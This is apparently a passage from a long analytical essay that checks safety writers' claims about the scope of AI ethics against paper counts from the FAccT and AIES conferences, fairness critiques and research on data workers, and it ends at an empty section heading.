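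The safety texts these scholars cite are the pause letter, the extinction statement and a careers guide. None of them sets out to describe AI ethics, so they are evidence of neglect rather than caricature.

### Fairness as a diversion

Some of the harshest criticism of bias research came from people sympathetic to its aims, years before the pause letter. In *The Seductive Diversion of ‘Solving’ Bias in Artificial Intelligence*, published in December 2018, Powles and Nissenbaum complained that academics and businesspeople had swarmed to the problem of bias and were obsessing over versions of fairness they could express mathematically. They wrote that this wouldn't matter much if only engineers did it, but it had also narrowed the imagination of people in ethics, law and the media.

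They objected first that bias is a social problem, and that treating it as a computational one hides its causes. Second, reducing bias can make things worse. If a face recognition system works badly on women of color, its designers can add more photos of such women to the training data, but that improves a surveillance tool and exposes those women to it. Third, and most urgent in their view, the debate over bias distracts people from a larger question: "Should we be building these systems at all?" Companies may even find it convenient to admit to bias, because each small improvement counts as a victory while the systems continue to spread.

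A month later, Selbst, boyd and colleagues (2019) gave a more technical diagnosis in *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems*, presented at the conference now called FAccT. Computer science students learn early on to use abstraction, which means treating a system as a box with inputs and outputs and ignoring everything else. Researchers in fair machine learning had mostly drawn the box around the model and its data. Selbst and colleagues argued that this is a category error, because fairness is a property of social and legal systems such as courts and workplaces, and a model is only one part of such a system.

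Suppose a program that scores pretrial risk recommends jail for 20 of every 100 Black defendants and 20 of every 100 white defendants, and its makers guarantee equal treatment on that basis. The judge follows every recommendation to jail a Black defendant but overrules half of those to jail a white one. The court jails 20 percent of Black defendants and 10 percent of white ones. The program still scores perfectly on its bias metric, but the guarantee of equal treatment fails because it didn't account for the judge's decisions.

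Selbst and colleagues call this the framing trap, one of five they describe. The portability trap is reusing a fairness method in a setting where its assumptions don't hold. Programmers are especially prone to it because they are trained to value code that works anywhere. The formalism trap is supposing that a formula can capture everything people mean by fairness. Legality, for example, often depends on procedure as well as outcomes. Firing someone because of race is illegal, but firing the same person for another reason may be legal, and a metric that records only who lost a job doesn't distinguish the two cases. The other two are the ripple effect trap and the solutionism trap.

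The formalism trap also explains the stalemate over COMPAS, a program that scores how likely a defendant is to commit another crime. Journalists at ProPublica showed in 2016 that its error rates were unequal across groups. Northpointe, the company behind it, replied that the scores were equally accurate across groups and therefore fair. The two sides were using different definitions of fairness, and mathematics can't determine which definition a court should use.

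Selbst and colleagues said that most individual papers on fair machine learning were excellent on their own terms, and that they had done such work themselves. They agreed that much of the research was too narrow, but they wanted to reform it by including people and institutions in the analysis, whereas Powles and Nissenbaum thought the whole preoccupation with fair machine learning was a mistake.

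Others said outright that the missing subject was power. Pratyusha Kalluri titled a 2020 article in Nature "Don't ask if artificial intelligence is good or fair, ask how it shifts power". *The Forgotten Margins of AI Ethics* (Birhane, Ruane and colleagues, 2022) summarizes the argument that ethical work is genuine if it changes the material conditions of the most marginalized people and moves power toward them. A system could satisfy every fairness metric and still fail that test. For *Stop talking about AI ethics. It's time to talk about power*, Hao (2021) interviewed Kate Crawford, who described AI as a product of minerals from the Earth's crust and of human labor. The headline uses "AI ethics" as the name of a conversation that leaves out power, and ethics scholars now accuse safety writers of holding roughly that view.

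### What 526 papers left out

Birhane and colleagues tested such criticism by labeling all 535 papers that FAccT and AIES published from 2018 to 2021, and they analyzed 526 of them. They read each paper's abstract, introduction, and conclusion or discussion, then answered three questions about it.

They first asked whether the paper was *concrete* or *abstract*. A concrete paper discusses ethics in relation to an existing technology, a particular group of people or a specific social setting. An abstract paper has no such context and relies on universal principles, thought experiments or mathematical formulations.

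They then recorded how far the paper dealt with *disparate impact*, meaning harm that falls more heavily on some people than on others:

- **strong**, if exposing or tackling unequal impact was its main purpose;
- **medium**, if it dealt with the subject substantially but had another main purpose;
- **weak**, if it only mentioned the subject, perhaps in passing;
- **agnostic**, if it didn't mention any impact on people at all;
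- **inadequate**, if it treated the subject naively or might itself contribute to inequality.

For the strong, medium and weak papers, they also noted whether the paper named the groups that suffer the harm.

Two people independently labeled 91 percent of the papers. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was between 0.91 and 0.93 on the three questions. Kappa corrects for chance agreement and equals 1 when two people always agree. The two readers therefore applied the scheme consistently, but another team might have chosen a different one.

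Only 52 percent of the papers were concrete. Forty percent were agnostic and 31 percent were weak, so about seven in ten contained little or nothing about who bears the harm. Seventeen percent were medium, and the remaining papers, roughly one in eight, were strong or inadequate. Eighty-nine percent of the strong papers named the groups affected, compared with 37 percent of the weak ones. Race and gender were by far the most common dimensions.

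The picture improved over the four years. Strong and medium papers rose from 12 to 37 percent of the total, while agnostic papers fell from 61 to 29 percent. The two conferences developed differently, however:

| Share of papers | 2018 | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIES, concrete | 38% | 51% | 32% | 64% |
| FAccT, concrete | 56% | 49% | 68% | 54% |
| AIES, agnostic | 70% | 61% | 39% | 34% |
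| FAccT, agnostic | 12% | 32% | 28% | 22% |

The fall in agnostic papers happened mostly at AIES, which started out much more abstract than FAccT. FAccT's share of agnostic papers was higher in 2021 than in 2018, but the 2018 figure is based on only 16 papers, two of which were agnostic.

This study's main finding is closer to shallowness than narrowness, though people sometimes cite it as proof that AI ethics is narrow. The 40 percent of papers it classed as agnostic don't mention any effect on people, which would be odd if the field only compared how systems treat different groups. A philosophical paper on whether machines can have moral status, for example, would probably count as agnostic, and it has nothing to do with measuring bias. The study also had no categories for labor, surveillance or environmental harm, so its percentages don't measure how much research there was on any of them.

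Birhane and colleagues give better evidence of narrowness in an aside about their method. Some papers didn't fit their scheme, including one on China's Social Credit System, which rates citizens' conduct and attaches rewards and penalties. The researchers thought that paper was compelling, but they couldn't translate it into the "traditional 'fairness' template" that most FAccT and AIES papers seemed to follow. This is only an impression, but they had just read all the conferences' papers.

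They looked more closely at the papers that cited ProPublica's investigation of COMPAS, one of the most frequent citations in the collection. Many of these papers mentioned the investigation briefly, or borrowed its dataset, and then proposed a way to make such predictions fairer. Most didn't discuss what "reoffending" means in a country where the police are more likely to suspect some people than others. Many also didn't discuss how the data was produced, or whether better predictions would do marginalized people more harm than good.

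One of the examples was a statistical test for whether a classifier is fair, which its inventors demonstrated on the COMPAS data. They warned that a "vicious" inspector could misuse such a test, but Birhane and colleagues replied that this blames individual malice for what the justice system does routinely, through ordinary people doing their jobs. They argued that constantly adjusting the scores helps maintain a punitive system and pushes other questions out of AI ethics, such as how to help people return to society after prison.

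There were exceptions. One group of researchers studied racial bias in the arrest records used to make risk scores. Another worked with community organizers and people who had experienced marginalization to design a toolkit for auditing AI. Both projects involved technical work, so Birhane and colleagues weren't asking computer scientists to leave the field.

Their "inadequate" label is the most debatable part of the study. They gave it to a project with the Los Angeles City Attorney's office that predicted who was likely to be arrested again, so that social services could be ready to help. They acknowledged the project's good intention and healthy discussion of equity, but faulted the researchers for hardly considering how the predictions would affect a person's dealings with the justice system. Another reader might see the project as the sort of practical help that marginalized people need.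 The label depends on a political judgment about whether reform from inside such institutions does any good, and close agreement between two readers on the same team doesn't show that the judgment is right.

### What FAccT's own people complained about

For *Four Years of FAccT* (2022), Laufer, Jain and colleagues emailed a survey to 918 people who had written for, reviewed for or organized the conference between 2018 and 2021, and 60 replied. They also coded the conference's papers by topic and found, as the critics had, that fairness was the dominant topic.

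The response rate was 6.5 percent, so the replies can't show what most of the community thought. People with a grievance or a strong attachment to the conference were probably more likely to answer. Of the 54 who described their politics, two thirds chose "liberal" and none chose "conservative" or "libertarian". Laufer and colleagues also say they began convinced that the field needed more varied topics and politics. The questionnaire does show which complaints some insiders had and how they phrased them.

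Laufer and colleagues sorted the explanations for the field's limited influence into three groups. The first was insularity, with researchers failing to address the actual problems of affected communities and preferring to improve a technology slightly rather than ask whether it was appropriate. The second was narrow inquiry. One respondent complained that technical approaches offer "a very narrow view" of what law, policy and society understand by fairness, and another couldn't recall a FAccT paper that had nothing to do with machine learning. Respondents also warned that companies could use a narrow definition of fairness to excuse what they were already doing. The third was conceptual confusion, even over basic words such as "AI" and "algorithm". Several people also worried about industry's influence on the conference.

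Respondents rated algorithm development fairly high for intellectual merit but lower for its benefit to society. Although the conference's papers were mainly about fairness and machine learning, respondents gave algorithm development a lower priority for the future than three of the other four topics listed.

Respondents to the questionnaire also named values the field should address beyond fairness, accountability and transparency. The 36 answers included privacy, sustainability and safety, and some people wanted more scrutiny of power and capitalism. If people at the field's main conference thought in about 2021 that it still needed to add sustainability, a safety writer who left environmental impact out of a description of the field at that time had some excuse.

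Insiders disagreed about what was wrong with FAccT. Some thought it was too technical, but one had repeatedly heard people speak with "true disdain towards engineers". Another said that the conference was now all about criticism, and asked whether its members wanted to be "a community of people that complains about stuff". Laufer and colleagues describe a striking divide between technical researchers, social scientists and activists. One respondent described it as a split between people who accept incremental progress and people who think only revolutionary progress is meaningful.

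Later papers that repeat the criticism add less new evidence than they seem to. Straub, Morgan and colleagues (2023), in *A multidomain relational framework to guide institutional AI research and adoption*, also say that FAccT and AIES have concentrated on a handful of narrow topics, but they rely on Laufer, Birhane, Selbst and their colleagues for much of the evidence. Straub, Morgan and colleagues think it is reasonable for researchers to pay a good deal of attention to whether machine learning treats people fairly, because hospitals, police forces and courts already use it. They object that researchers rarely connect this work with other subjects.

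Raman, Gallegos and Srivathsa (2026) renewed the complaint about abstraction in *Abstracted Away*. Over six months, the three graduate students recorded 16 hours of discussion about their own experiences. They describe a data science assignment in which students modeled insurance risk from medical records and had to delete unusual patients as "noise". The students realized they belonged to the groups being removed. The assignment included a discussion question about the ethics of this, but the answer did not change what they had to do next.

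The evidence comes from three people's experience, and they criticize computational AI research in general, so it reveals little about the balance of topics in AI ethics. But AIES accepted the paper, and FAccT had already accepted the criticism from Selbst, Birhane, Laufer and their colleagues. The main AI ethics conferences have evidently been willing to publish attacks on a narrow, technical approach to ethics, including some on the conferences themselves.

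### Whether the two accounts contradict each other

When ethics scholars reply to outsiders, they list the subjects their field studies, while the field's internal critics complain about how much attention each subject gets. Both can be right, because Hanna and Bender can truthfully say that scholars study surveillance and exploited labor even if most of the papers at two conferences are about something else.

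The replies may describe the field's critical wing, while the self-criticism describes its technical majority. Birhane and colleagues divide the literature into work grounded in Western philosophy, work that uses mathematics and statistics, and critical studies of data and algorithms, which they consider the most promising. Bender, Gebru and Hanna mostly speak for the critical scholars. When they say "we study power", they describe their own work accurately, but an engineer who publishes fairness algorithms at the same conference may not recognize the description.

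The doubt about tractability in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* fits this reading, because it comes from engineers who find it hard to build systemic critique into a machine-learning system. Birhane and colleagues think there is too little systemic critique. These critics are probably looking at different parts of the literature, or they disagree about how much critique is enough.

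The two wings overlap. *Gender Shades*, which Gebru wrote with Joy Buolamwini, compared how accurately commercial programs classified the faces of different groups, and found that they did much worse on Black women than on white men. Its central result is a bias metric, yet Birhane and colleagues count it among the landmark studies because it demonstrated a specific failure affecting specific people. They accept measuring bias but object when researchers treat the number as the whole problem.

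Timing may explain some of the difference too. The main surveys of the field by insiders cover papers from 2018 to 2021, while most of the replies to outsiders date from 2023 or later. AIES was changing quickly, so a complaint that was fair in 2019 could have been out of date by the 2023 pause letter.

The field's name adds to the confusion. Bender attributed the labels "AI safety" and "AI ethics" to commentators, and the headline on Crawford's interview was a call to stop talking about AI ethics. If some people who study labor and power don't call their work "AI ethics", a safety writer who searches for that term will find a disproportionate amount of fairness research. This partly excuses a narrow description of the field but doesn't make it more accurate.

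The self-criticism gives safety writers a partial defense. Anyone who wrote in 2021 that FAccT papers concentrated on fairness was agreeing with many people at FAccT. But the claim that AI ethicists ignore power would have been false, because the critics were AI ethics scholars who published on power at the field's own conferences.

Safety writers also cannot use the internal criticism to support their own priorities. Powles and Nissenbaum called bias "a captivating diversion", much as Yudkowsky dismissed ethical discussion as a distraction. But critics within the field want more research on power and on the people whom AI already harms, while safety critics want more attention for other risks, above all the loss of human control.

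If a face recognition program fails more often on women of color, a fairness researcher might add photographs to the training data until the error rates match. Powles and Nissenbaum would rather the researcher ask whether anyone should build the program. Yudkowsky would presumably want the researcher to work instead on controlling far more capable systems, a problem that neither improving nor banning the program would solve.

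## What AI ethics papers are about, by count

Bias and fairness are by far the largest subject at the two main AI ethics conferences. Accountability also has a substantial share of the papers. The other four disputed subjects (labor, surveillance, environmental cost and corporate power) seem to get a few percent each. Safety writers therefore have much better evidence for calling AI ethics "mostly" about bias than for calling it "only" about bias.

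### FAccT's first four years

Besides surveying the FAccT community, Laufer and colleagues labeled by topic all 224 papers and extended abstracts that the conference published from 2018 to 2021. They started with the three topics in the conference's name, tested them on a fifth of the papers, and added a fourth, long-term impact, for subjects such as feedback loops and disinformation. Two of them then went through the full texts and gave each paper every label that applied.

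They found that 69 percent of the papers dealt with fairness, 26 percent with transparency, 26 percent with accountability and 17 percent with long-term impact. Thirty-one percent touched on other topics, such as privacy. The shares add up to 169 percent because a paper could have several labels. About 155 papers dealt with fairness and about 58 with accountability, and some may have dealt with both.

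Of all the papers, 69 percent were about fairness, and most of those looked at differences in outcomes between social groups, which is what a bias metric measures. Few dealt with fair procedure. More than a third of all the papers therefore looked at group differences in outcomes, so anyone who browsed FAccT's proceedings in 2021 would have come across a lot of this work.

The data these researchers used suggests what kind of bias they had in mind. Of the 75 papers that used a ready-made dataset, 14 used Adult Income, which contains census records from which a program predicts who earns a high salary. Another 13 used the COMPAS data on criminal defendants, and 8 used German Credit, which is about borrowers. All three datasets are for sorting people into categories that could affect how an institution treats them, not for studying rude chatbots.

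A quarter of FAccT's papers dealt with accountability, but far fewer dealt with forcing a company to answer for harm. Most of the accountability research was about self-governance, meaning technical tools for auditing a system or standards for the industry to adopt. According to Laufer and colleagues, it contained little about regulation or how to enforce compliance.

The researchers also ran a topic model on the 186 full-length papers. A topic model is a program that finds groups of words that tend to occur together, which people then name. They settled on 22 groups and discarded one that consisted of words like "may" and "possibly". Four of the remaining 21 groups were about fairness. Accountability was less prominent, but its weight rose every year from 2018 to 2021. Papers on law, social science and ethics also became more common.

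This study can't test most of the omission claim because its labels didn't include labor conditions, environmental impact or corporate power, and surveillance shared a label with privacy and profiling. A paper about the pay of data workers would have been counted under whatever else it discussed. The 69 percent also covers FAccT papers only through 2021, roughly the first fifth of the full papers the conference has now published.

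### Both conferences from 2018 to 2025

The count by Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh is more useful here because it includes AIES, covers several more years and has at least one label relevant to each of the five disputed subjects. They explored the papers with software that maps which words occur together, then refined a list of labels over three rounds. The final list has 60 risks, such as "liability and accountability gaps", and 79 remedies, such as "external and internal audits".

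One of the two then read the title and abstract of every paper and chose up to three labels from a list. The papers came in random order, and the list was in a different order for each paper, so a label didn't benefit from being near the top.

The first version of the study covers 1,770 ethics papers, and a later version covers 1,775. The counts for the bias and fairness labels are identical in both, and the shares differ by less than a fifth of a percentage point. With the later total, they are as follows:

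| Subject | Risk label | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bias | Bias in automated decision-making | 843 | 47.5% |
| Bias | Lack of suitable fairness measures | 319 | 18.0% |
| Accountability | Liability and accountability gaps | 161 | 9.1% |
| Corporate power | Corporate capture of governance and regulation | 75 | 4.2% |
| Surveillance | Mass data collection | 74 | 4.2% |
| Labor | Four labels added together | at most 62 | at most 3.5% |
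| Environmental cost | Four labels added together | at most 35 | at most 2.0% |

The four labor labels are abuse of data workers (16 papers), algorithmic management and surveillance of workers (22), job loss and wage polarization (15), and loss of skills (9). The four environmental labels are energy use and carbon emissions (14), unequal effects of climate change (12), unsustainable data centers (7), and mining and electronic waste (2).

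The sums are maximums because one paper can have several of the labels. For example, a paper that describes low-paid image annotators and warns that the model they are training will replace them could get the labels for data workers and for job loss, and so be counted twice. The number of papers with a labor label is between 22, if the largest group contains all the others, and 62, if there is no overlap.

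The same arithmetic makes it hard to say how many papers are about bias. At least 843 are, because they have the most common label, which concerns bias. Researchers also applied other labels about bias or fairness 953 times, including biased training of models, trade-offs between fairness and accuracy, and the lack of fairness measures. The tables don't show how many of these labels went to papers already among the 843. If they covered just 45 papers outside the 843, more than half of all the papers would be about bias or fairness. That seems very likely, although the published totals don't prove it.

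All the labels in the table for the five disputed subjects (accountability, corporate power, surveillance, labor and environmental cost) add up to 407, so they apply to at most 23 percent of the papers. The most common bias label alone applies to twice as many papers.

These figures aren't directly comparable with the 69 percent for FAccT. Laufer and colleagues used one broad category for everything related to fairness, while the 47.5 percent is for a single narrow label. They also read full texts and set no limit on the number of labels. These differences in method could account for the entire gap between 69 and 47.5 percent, so the gap doesn't show that the field is losing interest in bias.

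### Counting remedies instead of risks

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also labeled each paper by the remedies it proposed or studied, and some subjects look quite different in that count:

| Subject | Remedy label | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bias | Understanding sources of bias | 453 | 25.5% |
| Bias | Metrics for fairness | 370 | 20.8% |
| Bias | Participatory design with affected communities | 290 | 16.3% |
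| Accountability | Bringing AI under laws and regulations | 169 | 9.5% |
| Accountability | Documentation and standards | 167 | 9.4% |
| Accountability | Audits | 153 | 8.6% |
| Accountability | Redress and liability | 72 | 4.1% |
| Labor | Labor and crowdwork conditions | 59 | 3.3% |
| Environmental cost | Energy use and carbon footprint | 14 | 0.8% |

Accountability gains the most from the list of remedies, which has a whole group of labels for governance, accountability and compliance, while the list of risks has only one obvious label for it. The group's nine labels were applied 755 times in total. No paper could have more than three labels, so the group covers at least 252 papers, or 14 percent, and at most 43 percent. It is the second-largest group after fairness. It also includes international cooperation and the governance of open-source models, so not all of it is about holding someone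 responsible for harm.

The risk labels alone also badly undercount research on data workers. Only 16 papers have the risk label for abuse of data workers, but 59 have the remedy label for labor and crowdwork conditions. Many of the 59 may study how people do such work without claiming that anyone abuses them, or the annotator may have used up the three risk labels on other things.

The labels cover corporate power worst. None of the 79 remedies is about breaking up large companies, limiting their influence over research or organizing their workers, so a paper that argued for any of these would have to go under something else, such as regulation. The risk label, "corporate capture of governance and regulation", isn't much better. It leaves out monopoly and the concentration of computing power, so the 4.2 percent covers only part of the subject.

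Surveillance is just as hard to count. Mass data collection is only one form of it, and three related labels cover weak data protection (107 papers), accidental disclosure of identity (36) and the trade in personal data (23). If all of these counted as surveillance, the subject could reach 13.5 percent of the papers. But a study showing that a police face recognition program fails more often on Black people would probably be counted under bias in automated decisions. The researchers found the term "facial recognition" almost only in ethics papers, so those papers clearly discuss the topic, even though it has no label of its own.

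Bias and fairness is the largest subject, and its share is similar on both lists. Its labels make up about 43 percent of all the risk labels assigned (leaving out five labels for moral philosophy in the same group) and 40 percent of all the remedy labels. A small subject can triple in size or disappear depending on which list is used. These percentages count labels rather than papers, which avoids double counting.

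### Studying bias without a metric

Most of these papers don't seem to be about metrics, although the complaint is that safety writers reduce AI ethics to bias metrics. The two risk labels about measurement, a lack of good fairness measures and a lack of good bias measures, together apply to between 18 and 26 percent of the papers. On the list of remedies, fairness metrics account for 21 percent, and adding automatic bias detection and fairness benchmarks brings the total to at most 28 percent.

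Roughly a fifth to a quarter of the papers are about how to measure bias. Many others probably use a metric, as *Gender Shades* did, but their main contribution is something else, such as tracing where a bias comes from, involving affected people in a system's design, or examining how several kinds of disadvantage combine (158 papers). The participatory projects are especially hard to describe as work on bias metrics. A researcher who spends months with a community group deciding what a welfare agency's software should do is working on fairness, but may never calculate an error rate.

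A topic label also doesn't distinguish research from criticism of it. "Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems", in which Selbst and colleagues attack narrow fairness research, has "fairness" in its title and would presumably get a fairness label. Yet when Laufer and colleagues grouped papers by which ones cite each other, it was the most cited paper in a large group on social science, ethics and accountability. Counting it as a paper about bias isn't wrong, but many papers like it would give a different impression of the field than many papers proposing fairness algorithms.

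### How many papers are about offensive outputs

The largest main risk group by far in the study by Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh is called "Discrimination, exclusion, toxicity", but none of the labels inside it is for toxic text. They are about biased decisions, fairness measures, moral dilemmas and similar topics. The group's name comes from an older list of risks from language models, so its size in the chart is not evidence that offensive outputs are a major concern of AI ethics.

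No label covers offensive outputs in general, so the counts allow only a rough test. Fifteen papers, or 0.8 percent, have the remedy label for hate speech detection. One paper has the risk label for hate speech, harassment and bullying using language models, and none has the label for inciting violence.

A generous estimate could also include the 35 papers on biased content moderation and censorship, although many of those may criticize the filters rather than the speech, and the 113 papers on biased data generation. The study's examples of biased data generation include a review of how an image generator depicts LGBTQ+ couples, which is fairly close to offensive outputs, but also a paper on how training on synthetic data amplifies bias, which is not. Adding all of these brings the total to at most 9.2 percent of the papers.

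The true share could be higher, because some papers on toxic chatbots may have been counted under the general bias label. Silva's figure of about 16 percent also suggests this, though it includes polite stereotypes. But no count comes close to showing that ethicists spend most of their time on rude chatbots.

### How far to trust the labels

The most serious weakness is that one person assigned all the labels. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh acknowledge that nobody independently checked the labels. Birhane and colleagues had two people label most of their papers and reported how often the two agreed. Shuffling the papers and the list prevents some errors, but it doesn't help if the annotator's idea of "bias in automated decision-making" is broader than other people's. That label is so general that it may have served as a default for any paper about unfair treatment.

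A different annotator could easily change whether bias passes 50 percent. But at most 35 papers are about environmental impact, and the annotator would have to have missed more than 140 others for it to reach even a tenth of the total. Missing that many isn't plausible for a subject as recognizable as energy use.

A bigger problem for small subjects is that the annotator saw only titles and abstracts. As in Silva's count, a subject that a paper discusses at length but doesn't mention in the abstract goes unrecorded. The limit of three labels per paper also leaves out any fourth subject. "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", for example, covers environmental harm along with several other dangers, so three labels can't describe it well. "At most 3.5 percent" is therefore the maximum share of papers with a labor label, and the share that discuss labor could be higher.

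Two risk labels also appear twice in the tables, the second time with a count of one, which looks like a clerical slip. More importantly, the annotator labeled everything in two rounds, first using only the list for the paper's own field and then using the ethics and safety lists together. The captions don't show which round the counts come from. The shares are right only if the counts come from the first round, which seems likely because the totals come to a plausible 2.3 risk labels and 2.5 remedy labels per ethics paper.

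The sample's end date is unclear. The study says the papers were collected on 9 July 2025, yet some of the examples it cites are from AIES proceedings published in October 2025. *Understanding AI Trustworthiness* (Mehrotra, Huang and colleagues, 2025), a review of papers from the same two conferences, reports that the 2025 AIES proceedings still weren't available on 5 September. Those proceedings run to more than 2,700 pages, which probably means over 200 papers. If they are missing or only partly included, the count leaves out a large part of the most recent research.

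The totals count papers from 2018 and 2025 together, so they can't show whether ethicists have become more interested in labor or the environment. But Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh have made the full labeled dataset public, so someone could calculate the shares for each year and count how many separate papers have any bias label. That count would show whether such papers are a majority.

### Different samples, different fields

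Mehrotra and colleagues show how easily the topic counts change when papers are selected differently. They took every FAccT and AIES paper through mid-2025 that contained the word "trustworthiness", except for a few abstracts, and used a topic model to sort these 235 papers into four groups. The largest was transparency and accountability with 85 papers (36 percent), followed by explanations of AI decisions with 72 (31 percent), fairness and bias with 49 (21 percent), and general ethics and norms with 29 (12 percent). The accountability and explanation groups had grown recently, while the ethics group had declined.

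These papers come from the same conferences as the others, but fairness is no longer the dominant topic. The 235 papers are not necessarily typical of AI ethics, because people who write about trustworthiness are likely to write about transparency and explanations. But many outsiders first learn about a field by searching for a topic, and a safety researcher who searches for "trustworthy AI" will get a different idea of what ethicists do than a colleague who searches for "algorithmic bias".

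The two conferences cover only part of AI ethics research. FAccT's name begins with "fairness", so it attracts people who work on fairness. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh acknowledge that their sample leaves out work on the ethics, law and philosophy of AI that appears elsewhere. The conference figures probably understate research on data workers and the politics of big companies, because scholars who study these subjects often write books, reports and articles for journals in their own disciplines, which the figures don't include.

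But a great deal of fairness research appears elsewhere too. *Algorithmic Fairness over the Years* (Oloo and Lenders, 2025) analyzed 1,570 papers on algorithmic fairness from computer science and law, almost as many as FAccT and AIES have published on all subjects combined. *The methodology of studying fairness perceptions in Artificial Intelligence* (van Berkel, Sarsenbayeva and Goncalves, 2023) found 200 papers on how people perceive the fairness of algorithms at just two conferences, FAccT and CHI (the main conference on human-computer interaction). Both reviews selected papers because they were about fairness, so they can't show what share of AI ethics is about fairness. They do show that counting more venues wouldn't necessarily make the field look less focused on bias.

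Silva's count used a wider sample, drawn from ten conferences, and gave each paper one primary topic. Unfair allocation and representational harms together made up a little over a third of the ethics papers. A paper mainly about transparency and partly about bias doesn't count toward that third, but in the study by Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh it could have labels for both. The difference between "a third" and "about half" may mostly come from how many labels a paper can have.

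Published principles cover a much broader range of topics than research papers. *The global landscape of AI ethics guidelines* (Anna Jobin, Marcello Ienca and Effy Vayena, 2019) compared 84 sets of AI ethics guidelines from companies, governments and other organizations. Transparency appeared in 73, justice and fairness in 68, responsibility in 60, privacy in 47 and sustainability in only 14. *The Ethics of AI Ethics* (Thilo Hagendorff, 2020) compared 22 guidelines and criticized them for neglecting, among other things, the hidden social and ecological harms of AI.

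Both reviews are now dated, and a guideline can mention a value without anyone doing research on it. The reviews are still evidence of what people outside universities would have read at the time. Someone who learned about AI ethics from such documents in 2020 would have thought it was about fairness, transparency and responsibility, and would rarely have read about its environmental side. For that reader, leaving out the environment would be more excusable than leaving out accountability.

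### Which descriptions fit the numbers

The claim that AI ethics is *only* about bias is false, since 161 papers are about accountability gaps and 14 are about energy use. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh list the idea that AI ethics is "reducible to algorithmic fairness" among the oversimplifications that persist when the two fields avoid each other. But none of the named safety writers quoted earlier made so strong a claim.

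The claim that AI ethics is *mostly* about bias was true of FAccT up to 2021, if all fairness research counts as research on bias. It is probably true of FAccT and AIES together up to 2025. It is an exaggeration for the wider set of conferences that Silva studied, where bias is the main subject of a large minority of the papers. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, who want the two fields to get along, still describe the research as "heavily skewed" toward the group of risks that includes discrimination.

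By this standard, Kelsey Piper's statement in 2022 that ethics teams focus especially on data privacy and bias was a reasonable summary, although she was describing teams at companies as well as academic researchers. Yudkowsky's phrase "the field of AI bias" fairly describes the largest part of AI ethics, though not the whole field. Scott Aaronson's remark that ethicists mainly worry about AIs "being racist or things like that" is half right. Racial bias is a central concern of the research, but his examples were about a chatbot's output, and most of the research seems to be about how systems treat people.

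The claim that AI ethics papers are "mostly about bias *metrics*" is an exaggeration by every count. Even at FAccT in its early years, papers on unequal outcomes between groups may not have been a majority, and only a fifth to a quarter of the papers in the larger study are about measurement itself. The exaggeration matters if a safety writer goes on to argue that ethicists have a narrow technical toolkit, because the hundreds of papers on participatory design, audits and law are evidence against that.

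The counts support ethics scholars least on the environment and labor. If at most 2 percent of papers are labeled environmental and around 4 percent are labeled as being about labor, a short description of the field that omits both is fairly close to how its main conferences divide their attention, though it would still be false to say that ethicists ignore these subjects.

Only four of the eleven descriptions by safety writers and organizations mention accountability, which is the hardest omission to defend. By 2021 it was the subject of about a quarter of FAccT's papers, and its share was rising. Accountability and other work on governance also form the second-largest group in the list of remedies.

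## Research on labor, surveillance and environmental cost

Labor, surveillance and environmental cost each account for only a few percent of the papers at FAccT and AIES, but researchers have studied all three in depth. They have surveyed thousands of data workers on three continents, traced 19,000 computer-vision papers into patents, and corrected some famous figures about the energy AI uses. Most of this research appeared outside the two conferences, so the low counts and the ethics scholars' list of what they study can both be accurate.

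### The people who prepare the data

Data workers collect, label and filter the material that companies use to train AI. They might outline pedestrians in photographs, transcribe recordings, or sort violent text so that a chatbot can learn to avoid it.

The anthropologist Mary Gray and the computational social scientist Siddharth Suri brought this work to a wide readership with their 2019 book *Ghost Work*. Both were at Microsoft Research, and one of the four platforms they studied was Microsoft's own. According to a review in Jotwell, they spent five years on the book and drew on more than 200 interviews and tens of thousands of survey responses. The workers they describe lived in the United States and India.

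The platforms promise to eliminate the cost of recruiting and managing staff. As Gray and Suri explain in *Ghost Work Reader's Guide* (2019), much of that cost moves to the workers, who spend unpaid hours hunting for tasks and can lose an account, along with their last payment, without explanation. In a national survey they ran with Pew Research, 30 percent of people who did such work said they had not been paid for work they had done. On Amazon Mechanical Turk, the first platform of this kind open to the public, only 4 percent of workers earned more than $7.25 an hour, the US federal minimum wage. But depending on the platform, 29 to 54 percent of workers gave a main motive other than money, such as learning new skills or being their own boss.

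*Where does AI come from?* (Tubaro, Casilli and colleagues, 2025) argues that the lack of an employment contract is not the root of the problem. It looked like the root because much of the early research was about Mechanical Turk, where everyone is nominally self-employed. The paper draws on 908 questionnaires from workers on a French platform, 294 collected in Madagascar, and 2,428 from Spanish and Latin American workers on two international platforms, along with interviews with more than 360 people.

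Conditions differed widely among the three main countries. In France, about two thirds of the workers did data tasks alongside another job. In Madagascar, many had contracts, offices and colleagues, but the contracts were often short, payments came late, and wages rose more slowly than prices. In Venezuela, people worked alone from home for hard currency. Some solved captchas, the puzzles websites use to keep out bots, for between $0.50 and $1.50 per thousand.

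Tubaro and colleagues conclude that data workers do badly because they are outside the companies that profit from AI, whatever their legal status, so turning freelancers into employees would not be enough. They suggest adapting a French law that makes large companies responsible for labor conditions throughout their supply chains. They used different methods in different countries and warn against strict comparisons, but the Malagasy evidence alone shows that a contract doesn't guarantee decent conditions.

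Miceli and Posada (2022), in *The Data-Production Dispositif*, connected labor with bias. They read 210 sets of instructions for data tasks and interviewed 41 workers, six managers and eight of the machine-learning practitioners who order such work. The workers were on three platforms in Venezuela and at one outsourcing company in Argentina. Miceli and Posada found that clients decide in advance how workers should interpret the data, and that workers who badly need the income don't argue.

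Suppose a client tells workers to label every face in a collection as male or female. A worker thinks some faces fit neither label, but the platform rejects unlabeled images and doesn't pay for them, so the worker picks a label anyway. The finished dataset then seems to show that human observers found two clear categories, when the client chose them. A researcher who later uses this dataset to measure a model's bias will use the same two categories.

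Listing bias and labor as separate subjects can therefore be misleading. The finding also concerns safety researchers, who rely on paid human judgment too. *The dual footprint of artificial intelligence* (2025) counts red teaming, in which people probe a model for harmful outputs, as a form of data work. A safety writer who describes AI ethics without mentioning labor omits research on people who help make models safer.

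### When workers do the research

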